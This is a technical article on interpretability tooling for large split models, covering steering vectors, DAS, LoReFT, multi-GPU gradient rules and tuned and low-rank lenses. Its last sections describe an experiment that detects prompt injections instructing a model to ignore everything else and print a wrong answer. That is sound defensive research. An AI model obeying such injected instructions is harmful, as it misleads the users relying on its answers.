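A feature's direction can serve as a steering vector. If d is the feature's column in W_dec, adding αd to the residual stream makes the feature stronger, and subtracting it makes the feature weaker. Goodfire reports that it can adjust features this way while Kimi K2 Thinking generates its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer). Goodfire says the steering builds on the collection code but doesn't explain how the steering works.

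The best public description of this work comes from a demonstration in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire. Bissell asked a Kimi K2 model, running on eight GPUs, to find a bug in SGLang's code. While it worked, he turned on feature 43205, which Goodfire had associated with Gen Z slang. Both the chain of thought and the output changed to slang, but the model could still call tools. Bissell said other features affected how concise the model was and which programming languages it used.

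Such a specific change is fairly good evidence that the feature is related to slang, since a random vector would be unlikely to produce it. The demonstration doesn't show whether the model became worse at finding bugs. Goodfire gives no success rate, range of strengths or comparison with other vectors. Bissell also called the demo "pretty hacky" and said it was fragile behind the scenes.

Goodfire says that prompting, unlike steering, generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning. That is doubtful, because a model reads its prompt before it starts to reason. Goodfire could have made a simple comparison by asking Kimi to think and answer in slang. In the interview, Deng said that steering in Goodfire's first public product had been less effective than prompting or fine-tuning.

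Unlike collecting activations, steering needs the same edit on all eight GPUs and has to work during decode, where running without CUDA graphs causes a larger slowdown. Turning a feature off halfway through an answer also doesn't fully undo the edit, because the slang already written and its KV cache remain.

Goodfire's post describes activations from a single layer, but Latent Space's summary says that the demonstration steered several layers. Goodfire may have trained more autoencoders or added the same direction at each layer.

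### Other work on models of this size

Goodfire had already trained and released sparse autoencoders for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. In its post on Kimi, Goodfire doesn't announce a release of the autoencoder or the SGLang fork, so outside researchers can't repeat the steering demonstration directly.

Other tools can collect the activations. vLLM-Lens has open code and has run on Kimi K2.5. vLLM's own system for saving hidden states handles chunked prompts and works with tensor parallelism on one machine. It saves hidden states only for prompt tokens, which are all that Goodfire's method needs. However, its first version blocks the engine while writing to disk.

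The largest comparable collections come from developers who want to make models faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model generates several candidate tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Developers often train the draft model on the large model's activations. TorchSpec sends Kimi K2.5's activations over the network to the GPUs that train the draft model, without writing them to disk. At four vectors per token, storing the activations for 6 billion tokens would have taken about 344 TB.

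Streaming activations suits an autoencoder that researchers will train only once. Goodfire saved 33 TB of activations, so it could try different numbers of features without rerunning Kimi, which would take about 480 GPU-hours each time.

Developers have since used the same approach on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its width is still 7,168, so each saved vector takes up no more space. One draft model, *Kimi-K3 DSpark*, was trained on activations from three layers, streamed from vLLM. These projects read activations without changing them. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) adds a test on a small example to check that the collected activations, the training code and SGLang agree before a long run begins.

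Goodfire's more recent research may need different data. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers can study a model's own neurons instead of training an autoencoder to untangle them, and reported similar results on models up to the size of Kimi K3. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations in each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

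Goodfire's Kimi dataset leaves out the hidden values of these neurons. Nine experts are active per token, so one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking produces 18,432 of these values. They take up about 37 KB per token, compared with 14 KB for the residual stream. If Kimi's neurons are as sparse as Qwen's, storing only the strongest 8% with their positions would take about 6 KB per token, but the code would first have to collect them from all eight GPUs.

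## Training an intervention while the model is split

Goodfire trained its autoencoder on saved activations, so Kimi K2 Thinking didn't have to run during training. Training an intervention based on its effect on the model's output is more demanding, because every step needs a gradient that runs back through part of the model. In a split model, that gradient also crosses between GPUs, and each GPU has to make the right update.

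### Distributed alignment search

pyvene's example of a module that learns where a model encodes a country's capital uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. "Distributed" refers to information spread over many neurons and has nothing to do with GPUs.

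DAS is a form of activation patching in a learned basis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) puts it. It swaps only the part of the activation that lies along a few learned directions:

new activation = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the activation in the run under study (the base run), and s is the activation at the same place in a run on another prompt (the source run). Each row of R is a direction, and the rows are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Rb and Rs are the components of b and s along these directions.

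Suppose R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), b is (5, 0) and s is (0, 10). Then Rb is 3 and Rs is 8, so the edit adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and the new activation is (8, 4). Its component along the learned direction is now 8, the same as the source's, and its perpendicular component is unchanged.

To train R, researchers first write their hypothesis about how the model solves a task as a small program with named variables. The program predicts what the model should answer after a swap of one variable. Gradient descent then adjusts only R to make the model give that answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model answers as the program predicts.

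Learning the directions can give a much higher IIA than searching over individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. With the best settings, the directions DAS learned for the two equality judgements reached an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%.

A high IIA is good evidence that the directions carry the variable, but a flexible search can also produce one by chance. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions it needs. Alpaca had to say whether a price lies between two bounds, and it was right 85% of the time. The hypothesis that it checks each bound separately reached an IIA of 86%, compared with 70% for a hypothesis based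 on the midpoint.

They then repeated the search on a randomly initialised model of the same size, which couldn't do the task at all. The IIA still reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. When they changed the prompts, the random model's IIA fell to 0%, while the results on Alpaca mostly held up. They expect chance findings like this to be more common in very large models, so testing on new prompts is even more important there.

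### LoReFT

LoReFT, from *ReFT* (2024), uses almost the same formula but needs no source run:

new activation = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

The target value is Wh + c, where h is the activation and the matrix W and the vector c are also trained. With h = (5, 0), W = (0.2, 0) and c = 7, the target is 8, so the result is again (8, 4).

Researchers train LoReFT to make a frozen model do a task better. It set records on commonsense reasoning and instruction-following with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA. This shows that a small edit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the unedited model uses the directions the edit changes.

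Many different steering directions may work. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained a set of steering vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one for each layer in a range. They then trained seven more sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set and still scored 62.0% with the eighth.

### The size of the intervention

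The original form of DAS learns a full rotation of the activation, stored as a square matrix. At a width of 8,192, as in Llama 3.3 70B, the matrix has 67 million entries. Training it with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per entry (4 for the entry itself, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages), or 1.07 GB in total.

Learning only the directions that the swap uses takes less memory. In Alpaca, each variable needed 5–10% of the dimensions. At a width of 8,192, 10% would be 819 directions, which would take about 107 MB to train.

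A LoReFT edit is smaller still. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that four directions are often enough. With four, R and W have 32,768 numbers each and c has four, so the edit has about 65,000 parameters and takes 1 MB of memory. Any GPU can hold that, so the memory problem in training comes from the frozen model.

### How far back the gradient runs

Suppose the edit comes after layer 50 of an 80-layer model, counting from 0. The gradient runs back from the loss through layers 79 to 51 to the intervention's parameters and stops there. Layers 0 to 50 need no backward pass because nothing in them is being trained. In DAS, the source run also needs no backward pass and can end at layer 50.

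The 29 layers after the edit are frozen, but the forward pass still has to store their activations because the backward pass needs them to compute the gradient. In the small network from earlier, the gradient depends on which hidden values ReLU sets to zero. For the input (1, 2), all four hidden values stay positive, and the gradient of the output with respect to the input is (0, 4.5). For the input (2, 1), the second hidden value is negative before ReLU, so it becomes zero and contributes nothing, and the gradient is (2, 2.5).

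Backpropagating through multiplication by a frozen matrix doesn't require storing the input. NVIDIA's frozen linear layer, for example, saves its weights for the backward pass but not its input. Backpropagating through the nonlinear functions, normalisations and attention does require their activations.

In Llama 3.3 70B, each MLP has 28,672 hidden values per token, and the backward pass needs about three vectors of that length. At 2 bytes per number, that is 172 KB per token per layer, or 5 MB per token over 29 layers, plus the memory that attention needs.

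| Training data | Tokens | MLP activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 16 short prompts | 240 | 1.2 GB |
| One long text | 2,048 | 10 GB |
| 32 long texts | 65,536 | 327 GB |

DAS usually works with short prompts and needs little memory. For long texts, researchers can process one or two at a time and add up the gradients before each update. They can also use gradient checkpointing, which keeps only each layer's input (16 KB per token here) and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. *PreFT* uses both methods to train edits on an 8-billion-parameter model. Recomputing a layer can run its hooks a second time, so a hook that appends activations to a list may store them twice. An edit that uses random numbers has to draw the same ones during recomputation, so NVIDIA's checkpointing code restores the random state.

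The model's weights also have to be frozen. PyTorch models normally load with gradients enabled for every weight, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would otherwise produce 140 GB of unused gradients.

A researcher training an edit at one late layer may be able to avoid splitting the model during training. Since nothing before the edit changes, the researcher can run layers 0 to 50 once, save the residual stream for every prompt, and then load only the later layers and the final matrix, which take about 51 GB and fit on one H100. The saved vectors for 3,584 prompts of 15 tokens take 0.9 GB. This helps much less when the edits begin early in the model, such as at layer 5 in Cai and colleagues' work.

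### Layer placement and pipeline parallelism

With layer placement, the intervention's parameters go on the edited layer's GPU, which is `cuda:2` for layer 50 in the four-GPU example. PyTorch can pass gradients through a copy between devices, so the gradient travels back from `cuda:3` to `cuda:2` automatically. Only one copy of the parameters exists, and it receives the whole gradient.

Hugging Face intends `device_map` for inference. In *Using device_map='auto' for training*, however, songs1 tried training with it on two GPUs and found that the loss fell and the weights changed. In reply, muellerzr recommended DeepSpeed or FSDP instead.

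A falling loss is weak evidence that the gradient is right. If one block ran with gradient tracking off, the gradient could still flow around it along the residual stream but would lack that block's contribution. A better test is to change one parameter slightly and compare the change in the loss with the gradient. In the small network, raising the second input from 2 to 2.01 should raise the output by 0.045.

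Under pipeline parallelism, only the process that runs layer 50 should create the intervention and its optimiser. The processes that run later layers pass the gradient back to it, and those that run earlier layers can skip the backward pass. DAS needs no extra exchange between processes, because the base and source activations come from the same layer.

### Combining gradients from several GPUs

The other ways of splitting a model can leave a copy of the parameters on every GPU. Whether a script has to combine the copies' gradients depends on what each GPU computed. The table shows two edits to the small network on two GPUs, with the network's output as the loss. One edit adds a trainable vector to the input, and the other adds a single trainable number, α, to all four hidden values.

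| Edit and split | Gradient on GPU 0 | Gradient on GPU 1 | Correct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector on the input, tensor parallelism | (0, 4.5) | (0, 4.5) | (0, 4.5), already complete |
| α on sliced hidden values | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5, the sum |
| α after gathering the slices | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5, already complete |
| Vector on the input, sequence parallelism | (0, 4.5) | (2, 2.5) | (2, 7), the sum |
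| Vector on the input, FSDP | (0, 4.5) | (2, 2.5) | (1, 3.5), the average |

**Whole activations.** In the first row, GPU 0's hidden values produce the gradient (−1, 3) and GPU 1's produce (1, 1.5). An all-reduce during the backward pass adds them, so both GPUs receive (0, 4.5). NVIDIA's documentation gives this rule for an activation that every GPU has a copy of: the forward pass copies the activation, and the backward pass all-reduces its gradient. Each GPU can then update its own copy of the vector. If the script added the gradients again, they would be twice the correct size.

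**Slices.** α affects the output through two hidden values on each GPU. The normal backward pass doesn't add the two effects, because the model itself has no parameter shared between the slices. The script has to do it before the optimiser step:

```python
loss.backward()
for p in edit.parameters():
    dist.all_reduce(p.grad, op=dist.ReduceOp.SUM, group=tensor_group)
optimizer.step()
```

Without the sum, the two copies of α would diverge. If the edit instead has a separate number for each neuron, each GPU can keep and update the numbers for its own neurons without exchanging data with the other.

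**Gathered slices.** FlexModel and NDIF join the slices before an edit and divide the result afterwards. Training an edit this way requires a matching step in the backward pass for each exchange. Under NVIDIA's rules, a split in the forward pass becomes an all-gather in the backward pass. Both GPUs then have the gradient for all four hidden values, (1, 2, 1, 0.5), so α's gradient is complete on both. PyTorch's basic `all_gather` function doesn't pass gradients back, so the code needs a version that does.

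Under **sequence parallelism**, each GPU has full-width vectors for only some of the tokens. In the table, the token on GPU 0 has the input (1, 2) and the token on GPU 1 has (2, 1). Each GPU receives the complete gradient for its token, and the script has to add the two gradients. The same edit needed no sum under ordinary tensor parallelism, so turning on sequence parallelism can break a training script that was correct before.

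Under FSDP, each GPU processes different examples and computes the average loss on its own share, so the gradients need averaging. FSDP does this for the parameters it manages. If the intervention is outside FSDP, the script has to average the intervention's gradients. A plain average is slightly wrong when the GPUs have different numbers of answer tokens. If GPU 0 has 100 and GPU 1 has 300, each token on GPU 0 counts three times as much as each token on GPU 1. This problem doesn't arise in DAS when every prompt has a one-token answer.

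The gradient passes through the frozen layers after the edit, so FSDP also has to gather their weights a second time. An older version of FSDP needed a special option to handle frozen and trainable parameters in one group, which Cai and colleagues' training command turns on.

### Starting values and orthonormal directions

Copies of an intervention's parameters that receive equal gradients stay equal only if they start equal. Megatron Core's default random state is the same on all the GPUs that share a layer, so it can give every copy of an edit on the whole residual stream the same initial values. The tensor-parallel random state differs between those GPUs, which suits parameters that belong to separate slices. A third state is only for the expert layers of mixture-of-experts models. A script can also create the initial values on one GPU and send them to the others.

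A test before training may not reveal a mismatch between the GPUs' copies of the intervention. *PreFT* starts LoReFT with W equal to R and c at zero, so the untrained edit changes nothing and training doesn't begin by repairing damage to the model. Suppose GPU 0 draws the direction (0.6, 0.8) and GPU 1 draws (0.8, −0.6). Neither edit changes the activation at first, so the outputs match those of the unedited model. After the first update, the GPUs add different vectors to what should be identical copies of the residual stream.

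The rows of R also have to stay orthonormal. If an update changed (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.9), its squared length would be 1.17, and each swap would overshoot the source value by 17% of the difference between the source and original values. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by training unconstrained parameters from which PyTorch computes an orthonormal matrix.

That computation needs complete rows of R. If GPU 0 held the 0.6 and GPU 1 held the 0.8, and each rescaled its own part to length 1, R would become (1, 1). Its squared length would be 2, and every swap would move the activation twice as far as it should. Since R is small for most edits, keeping a whole copy on each GPU is easiest.

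### Training the model's own weights

Interchange intervention training keeps the swap fixed and trains the model's weights. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) choose where in the model each variable of the small program should be, swap activations there, and train until the model's answers match the program's predictions.

The smallest example is a network that computes "A and B". It got all four inputs right, but only 81.25% of swaps had the predicted effect. One update raised that share to 100% without changing the network's answers. The other experiments trained an image classifier, a network that follows navigation commands, and BERT, a small language model. The method did better than data augmentation and multi-task training in all three.

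The gradient now continues back past the edit, dividing between the base run and the source run, so the earlier layers receive updates from both. Both runs have to keep their activations. Under FSDP, it is simplest to put the base and source prompts in the same batch on the same GPU, so that the hook copies from one row to another and the gradient doesn't have to move between GPUs.

Training all the weights also takes far more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.12 TB, which fills 14 H100s before counting activations. On 16 H100s, FSDP would put 70 GB on each and leave only 10 GB free.

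Training LoRA modules instead of all the weights avoids most of this. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) trains only LoRA modules in a related method, which applies a fixed steering vector at one layer during fine-tuning to keep the model from picking up a bad trait. A run on 4,681 samples of "evil" data took about 15 minutes on one H100.

### Why serving engines generally can't train

vLLM and similar engines are fast partly because they leave out everything a backward pass needs. They turn gradient tracking off and reuse the memory of each activation as soon as later layers no longer need it. Many of their optimised GPU operations have no backward version, and a CUDA graph recorded for inference contains only the forward pass. During generation, the KV cache holds keys and values with no record of how the model computed them.

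An engine can still generate the text that an intervention trains on. Cai and colleagues generate answers with vLLM and compute gradients with a separate copy of the model under FSDP. Both copies must have the current steering vectors. The researchers turned off CUDA graphs for these runs because their hook changes activations inside vLLM.

*PreFT* records its edits in the CUDA graph, so after each update the training process only has to send vLLM the new values in one call, and the next graph replay uses them. For reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, two H100s ran vLLM with tensor parallelism and two others did the training.

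Sending the update takes very little time. Cai and colleagues' default edit for Qwen3 4B has 40,960 numbers, or 82 KB at 16 bits, while the model's weights take about 8 GB. But the two copies of the model must apply the edit in the same way. *PreFT* trains its LoRA modules without dropout, which randomly zeroes some values, because vLLM would have no record of which values the training process had zeroed.

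### The largest models so far

There are few published examples of training an intervention on several GPUs, and they use much smaller models than the largest ones in the previous sections. For comparison, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) optimised a steering vector for a 14-billion-parameter model in about two hours on a single GPU.

| Work | Edit | Largest model trained | Hardware |
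|---|---|---|---|
| *ReFT* | LoReFT | LLaMA 13B | one GPU |
| *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* | steering vector | Qwen2.5 14B | one H200 |
| *PreFT* | ReFT edits at every layer | Llama 3.1 8B | two H100s with FSDP, or four for reinforcement learning |
| Cai and colleagues | steering vectors at 16 layers | Qwen3 14B | 8 or 32 H20s with FSDP |

*PreFT* also ran edits on Llama 3.1 70B, split across four H100s, but only to measure serving speed. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) trained a variant of ReFT on LLaMA-2 13B.

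Cai and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, then froze the original model and trained one vector per layer to make it imitate the improved version. On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement. They worked much less well when the model being imitated had been trained another way. Vectors close to the output also did poorly, but improved when their strength could vary from token to token.

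None of these runs had to split the model to fit it in memory. Qwen3 14B takes 28 GB at 16 bits, or 56 GB at the 32 bits that Cai and colleagues' command specifies for training, and an H20 has 96 GB. The extra GPUs let the researchers process more and longer answers. These runs are good evidence that trained edits work under FSDP. None of them trained an edit under layer placement or tensor parallelism, so the rules for those splits are based on the arithmetic above. In pyvene's paper, Wu and colleagues left multi-GPU training for future work. The lenses that Pettyjohn and colleagues trained on a 70-billion-parameter model are an easier case, since a lens's gradient doesn't have to pass through the model's later layers.

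Published work on DAS has used even smaller models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained it on Llama 3.1 8B to find where the model represents months, weekdays and hours. Each run used 3,584 pairs of prompts in batches of 16 for eight epochs, or 1,792 steps.

The same run looks feasible on a 70-billion-parameter model. If each step took three seconds, slightly longer than patching a batch of that size, the run would finish in 90 minutes. Mapping a whole model would take much longer, because DAS needs a new training run for every layer and position. Covering 80 layers and 15 positions would take 1,200 runs, or 75 days. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues reduced the search by testing only seven of the 32 layers.

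## Training readout probes at every layer: the tuned lens and OmniLens

A lens turns an activation into a prediction of the next token without changing the model's run. Some lenses have trained parameters, and on a split model a researcher has to decide which GPUs hold them, as with a trained edit. Memory is the main difficulty because researchers usually want a lens at every layer.

### The tuned lens

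The logit lens works poorly on some models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, its top prediction is often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a trained correction for each layer:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and Norm and W_U are the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which stay frozen. The matrix A_ℓ maps the layer's directions to those the last layer uses. The vector b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average.

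Training makes the lens's prediction q_ℓ match the model's final prediction p. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

loss = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q_ℓ(v)]

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the lens gives them 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, the loss is 1.85. It would be zero if the two predictions were the same.

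The model supplies the targets, so training the lens needs no labelled data. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. To check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, they removed directions from the activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, one at a time, and measured the effect on the lens's and the model's predictions. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

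A tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final answer, so it can miss an intermediate step that the activation also contains. The Jacobian lens avoids this by replacing the trained map with the average effect that small changes in the activation have on later layers. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers ready-made versions for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B.

### Lenses beside a split model

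To train a lens on layer 50, the software has to bring together the layer's activation, the output matrix W_U and the model's final prediction. With layer placement, the activation may be on `cuda:2` and W_U on `cuda:3`. With tensor parallelism, every GPU has the whole activation, but W_U may be split by vocabulary. With FSDP, W_U is split across the GPUs except while the model is using it.

Choi and colleagues dealt with this in a small demonstration of FlexModel on LLaMA-2-13B. They hooked the residual stream at every layer and gave the lenses their own complete copies of the normalisation weights and W_U, using a FlexModel function that collects the pieces of a weight given its name and full shape. To save time, the demonstration used texts of at most 128 tokens. In one of them, the word "offensives" takes three tokens. After the first two, most lenses from layer 4 to layer 25 predicted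 "against", while those from layer 26 on predicted the correct ending, "ives". Choi and colleagues show only this example and don't measure how accurate the lenses were.

The demonstration also copied activations more often than necessary. FlexModel sends every activation to rank 0, so activations needed a second transfer to reach a lens on another GPU. If rank 0 had already moved an activation to CPU memory, it had to copy the activation back to a GPU before sending it, because the communication library works only with GPU memory.

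The tuned lens library avoids these detours by training each lens on the GPU that has the activation. According to Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses*, its FSDP option shards only the model, and every GPU keeps a full copy of the lenses. These copies take a lot of memory in a wide model, because the number of entries in A_ℓ is the square of the width. At Llama 3.3 70B's width of 8,192, one lens has 67 million parameters and a set of 80 has 5.4 billion. At 12 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, the set takes 64 GB on every GPU.

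Computing the loss also takes memory because each lens produces logits for the whole vocabulary at every token. The software can process one lens at a time, but long texts and large batches still fill a GPU's memory quickly.

### Low-rank maps

OmniLens, which Pettyjohn and colleagues released in August 2026, reduces both costs. Instead of a full matrix, each lens learns a small change to the identity:

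A_ℓ = I + C_ℓ D_ℓ

D_ℓ reduces the activation to r numbers, and C_ℓ expands them back to full width. Here r is the matrix rank of the change, which is unrelated to the ranks of GPU processes. With r = 64, a lens for Llama 3.3 70B has about 1.06 million parameters, 98.4% fewer than a full matrix. The smaller size makes it feasible to use lenses at six places in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention block and the MLP.

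| Lenses for Llama 3.3 70B | Number of lenses | Trainable parameters | Training memory for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, one per layer | 80 | 5.4 billion | 64 GB |
| Full matrix, six per layer plus two | 482 | 32.4 billion | 388 GB |
| OmniLens, six per layer plus two | 482 | 0.51 billion | 6.1 GB |

On GPT-2 Small, the smaller lenses were nearly as good on average as full matrices, with a mean KL divergence from the model's prediction of 0.600 compared with 0.543. But the two kinds of lens gave the same top prediction only 70% of the time on average, and 57% at the first layer. Researchers should therefore be cautious about interpreting a single word from an early layer.

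This test also gives little evidence about whether 64 is enough for a 70-billion-parameter model, since 64 is a twelfth of GPT-2 Small's width but only 1/128 of Llama 3.3 70B's. On Llama 3 8B, where Pettyjohn and colleagues could still train full matrices, the full lenses reached the model's final answer four to five layers earlier on average. Anyone using OmniLens to find the layer at which a model arrives at its answer would therefore identify a later layer than with a tuned lens.

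It isn't clear why such small maps work. *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) found that the full maps in several model families are already close to low rank. Pettyjohn and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. Cutting a trained full map to rank 64 raised the last layer's KL divergence by 54%, but training at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens. Either way, training a small map directly works better than compressing a large one.

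### Computing the loss on part of the vocabulary

The second technique computes the loss over only part of the vocabulary, and comes in two versions. The simpler one, Top-k, keeps the k tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and rescales the model's and the lens's probabilities to add up to 1 over those tokens. This takes little compute but can miss large errors. In the three-word example with k = 2, the model's 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3, and so do the lens's 0.06 and 0.03. The loss is zero even though the lens gives 91% of its probability to the third word.

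The other version, Top-k+IS, also draws a random sample of the remaining tokens and weights them so that the loss is correct on average. Converting logits to probabilities still requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, but Top-k+IS can compute that sum in chunks and discard each chunk after use. The table shows results on GPT-2 Small.

| Tokens scored | Peak memory | KL, all layers | KL, first four layers | KL, last layer |
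|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 0.600 | 1.019 | 0.043 |
| Top 512 | 4.8 GB | 0.903 | 1.631 | 0.050 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.637 | 1.062 | 0.067 |

Top-k saves the most memory but makes the early lenses much worse. Pettyjohn and colleagues therefore used Top-k+IS for most of their experiments.

Scoring a different set of tokens at each position creates another memory problem, because ordinary code first copies the matching rows of W_U for each position. With 8,192 positions, 512 tokens per position and a width of 4,096, the copies take 68.7 GB. Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote a GPU operation that never stores these copies and needs 0.15 GB in total.

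Using low-rank lenses matters more than using a lower-memory loss for scaling to 70 billion parameters. With low-rank lenses, training used 35.5 GB per GPU with the full-vocabulary loss and 34.7 GB with Top-k+IS, so both fit on a 40 GB card. The lower-memory loss is useful for longer texts. On the 8B model, training with the full-vocabulary loss ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens, while both lower-memory versions worked at 4,096.

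### Dividing the work among 96 GPUs

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses for Llama 3.3 70B on 24 machines with four 40 GB A100s each. FSDP sharded the model across all 96 GPUs, and every GPU kept a full copy of the 482 lenses. Training the lenses didn't require gathering activations, so the GPUs only had to combine the lenses' gradients. Training took about 1,440 GPU-hours, or 15 hours on all 96.

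Running the model during training makes sense with 482 lenses. The run used about 98 million tokens, and saving their activations beforehand, as Goodfire did for its autoencoder, would have taken 1.6 TB per lens, or 776 TB in total.

Pettyjohn and colleagues write that they couldn't train full matrices at this size, but this was only because they kept a copy of every lens on every GPU. Splitting the 388 GB across 96 GPUs would put about 4 GB on each. The lenses also don't depend on one another, so a researcher could train the 80 residual-stream lenses ten at a time, at 0.8 GB per lens. Either approach would have provided the full-matrix comparison missing at 70 billion parameters.

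They also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B with one lens per layer. The loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2, and each step took about five and a half minutes. This shows that the software runs at that size, but eight steps are far too few to train a useful lens.

Lenses had been trained on models larger than 20 billion parameters before OmniLens. The OmniLens paper gives that figure as the earlier limit, but it is the size of the largest model in Belrose and colleagues' paper. Trimigno and colleagues trained low-rank lenses on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens*, a public collection of trained lenses, has folders for LLaMA 30B and 65B. OmniLens, at 70 billion parameters, is new mainly in the number of places it covers.

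### Detecting prompt injection

The first of OmniLens's three case studies repeats an experiment by Belrose and colleagues. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. For each question, they used the lenses to record the probability of every answer at every layer. They then trained an outlier detector only on normal prompts and tested whether it could detect the prompts with the added instruction.

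The score is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random attack as more unusual than a random normal prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The original detector scored close to 1 on five of nine tasks, but so did a simpler method that measures how far one middle layer's activation is from normal. Pettyjohn and colleagues added a tenth task and compared their lenses with the untrained logit lens:

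| Model | Logit lens, five easy tasks | OmniLens, five easy tasks | Logit lens, all ten | OmniLens, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.893 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.862 | 0.889 |

OmniLens roughly matches probes with full matrices, which scored 0.846 and 0.898 across all ten tasks on the two smaller models. But the logit lens, which needs no training, does as well as OmniLens on the easy tasks and better overall on those two models. OmniLens does better only on the largest model, mostly on knowledge questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 0.80 and the logit lens scored 0.68. Each task had 200 examples.

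### Choosing a layer for a missing fact

The second study concerns questions that need two facts, such as "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". The researchers run each question alongside a version that states the intermediate fact, such as "The capital of France is". They subtract one run's activation from the other's, multiply the difference by a strength, and add it to the run on the original question. They use the lens only to choose the layer, picking the one where the lens's probability for the right answer differs most between the two versions.

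At the best layer and strength, the edit raised the average probability of the right answer from 1.3% to 8.3% on the 8B model and from 2.9% to 14.6% on the 70B model. Pettyjohn and colleagues found these settings by trying many combinations, so the gains show that the edit works but don't show that the lens does.

At strength 4, editing at the layer selected with the lens achieved 61% of the largest possible gain on the 8B model, compared with 34% for editing at the last layer. On the 70B model the figures were 82% and 66%, but the selected layer was 78 and the last layer is 79, so the improvement came from moving the edit by one layer. At strength 1, the last layer was the best choice on both models, so a lens wasn't needed.

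### Where toxicity is visible and where edits reduce it

In the third study, Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce toxic text. They decoded each attention head's output on 200 toxic prompts and counted the toxic words among the 50 most likely tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the top five heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic words, and every lens they trained ranked the same head first.

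Zeroing the 15 heads ranked highest with OmniLens reduced toxicity by 16.7%, while zeroing random heads increased it slightly. This result is fragile. Zeroing the 15 heads chosen with a full-matrix lens reduced toxicity by only 0.8%, but under a gentler edit that subtracts a toxic direction, the full-matrix lens's choices reduced it by 23.3%, compared with 17.6% for OmniLens's. Each figure comes from a single run. In the 70B model, the top five heads accounted for only about 10% of the toxic words, and Pettyjohn and colleagues concluded that zeroing the highest-ranked heads worked no better than zeroing random ones.

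They then subtracted a toxic direction at all six kinds of place in the 8B model, and kept only edits that raised perplexity on ordinary text by at most 10%. Editing MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, by 34%, even though they had the fewest toxic words. This was about three times the reduction from editing attention heads. Editing MLP inputs made the text more toxic, although they had many toxic words. Editing attention inputs worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in the 8B model.

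Across the six types of location, the rank correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of editing was −0.43. With only six points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so this isn't good evidence of a general negative relationship. The MLP results do show that the two can differ.

This is plausible because a lens shows which words an activation points towards, but not whether later layers use that information. A component can also affect the output mainly by changing what later layers do, without pointing towards toxic words itself. *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a tool for reading and editing activations, gives another example. On questions that require combining two facts, the intermediate fact was readable at two tokens, but editing the activations showed that the model used it at only one.

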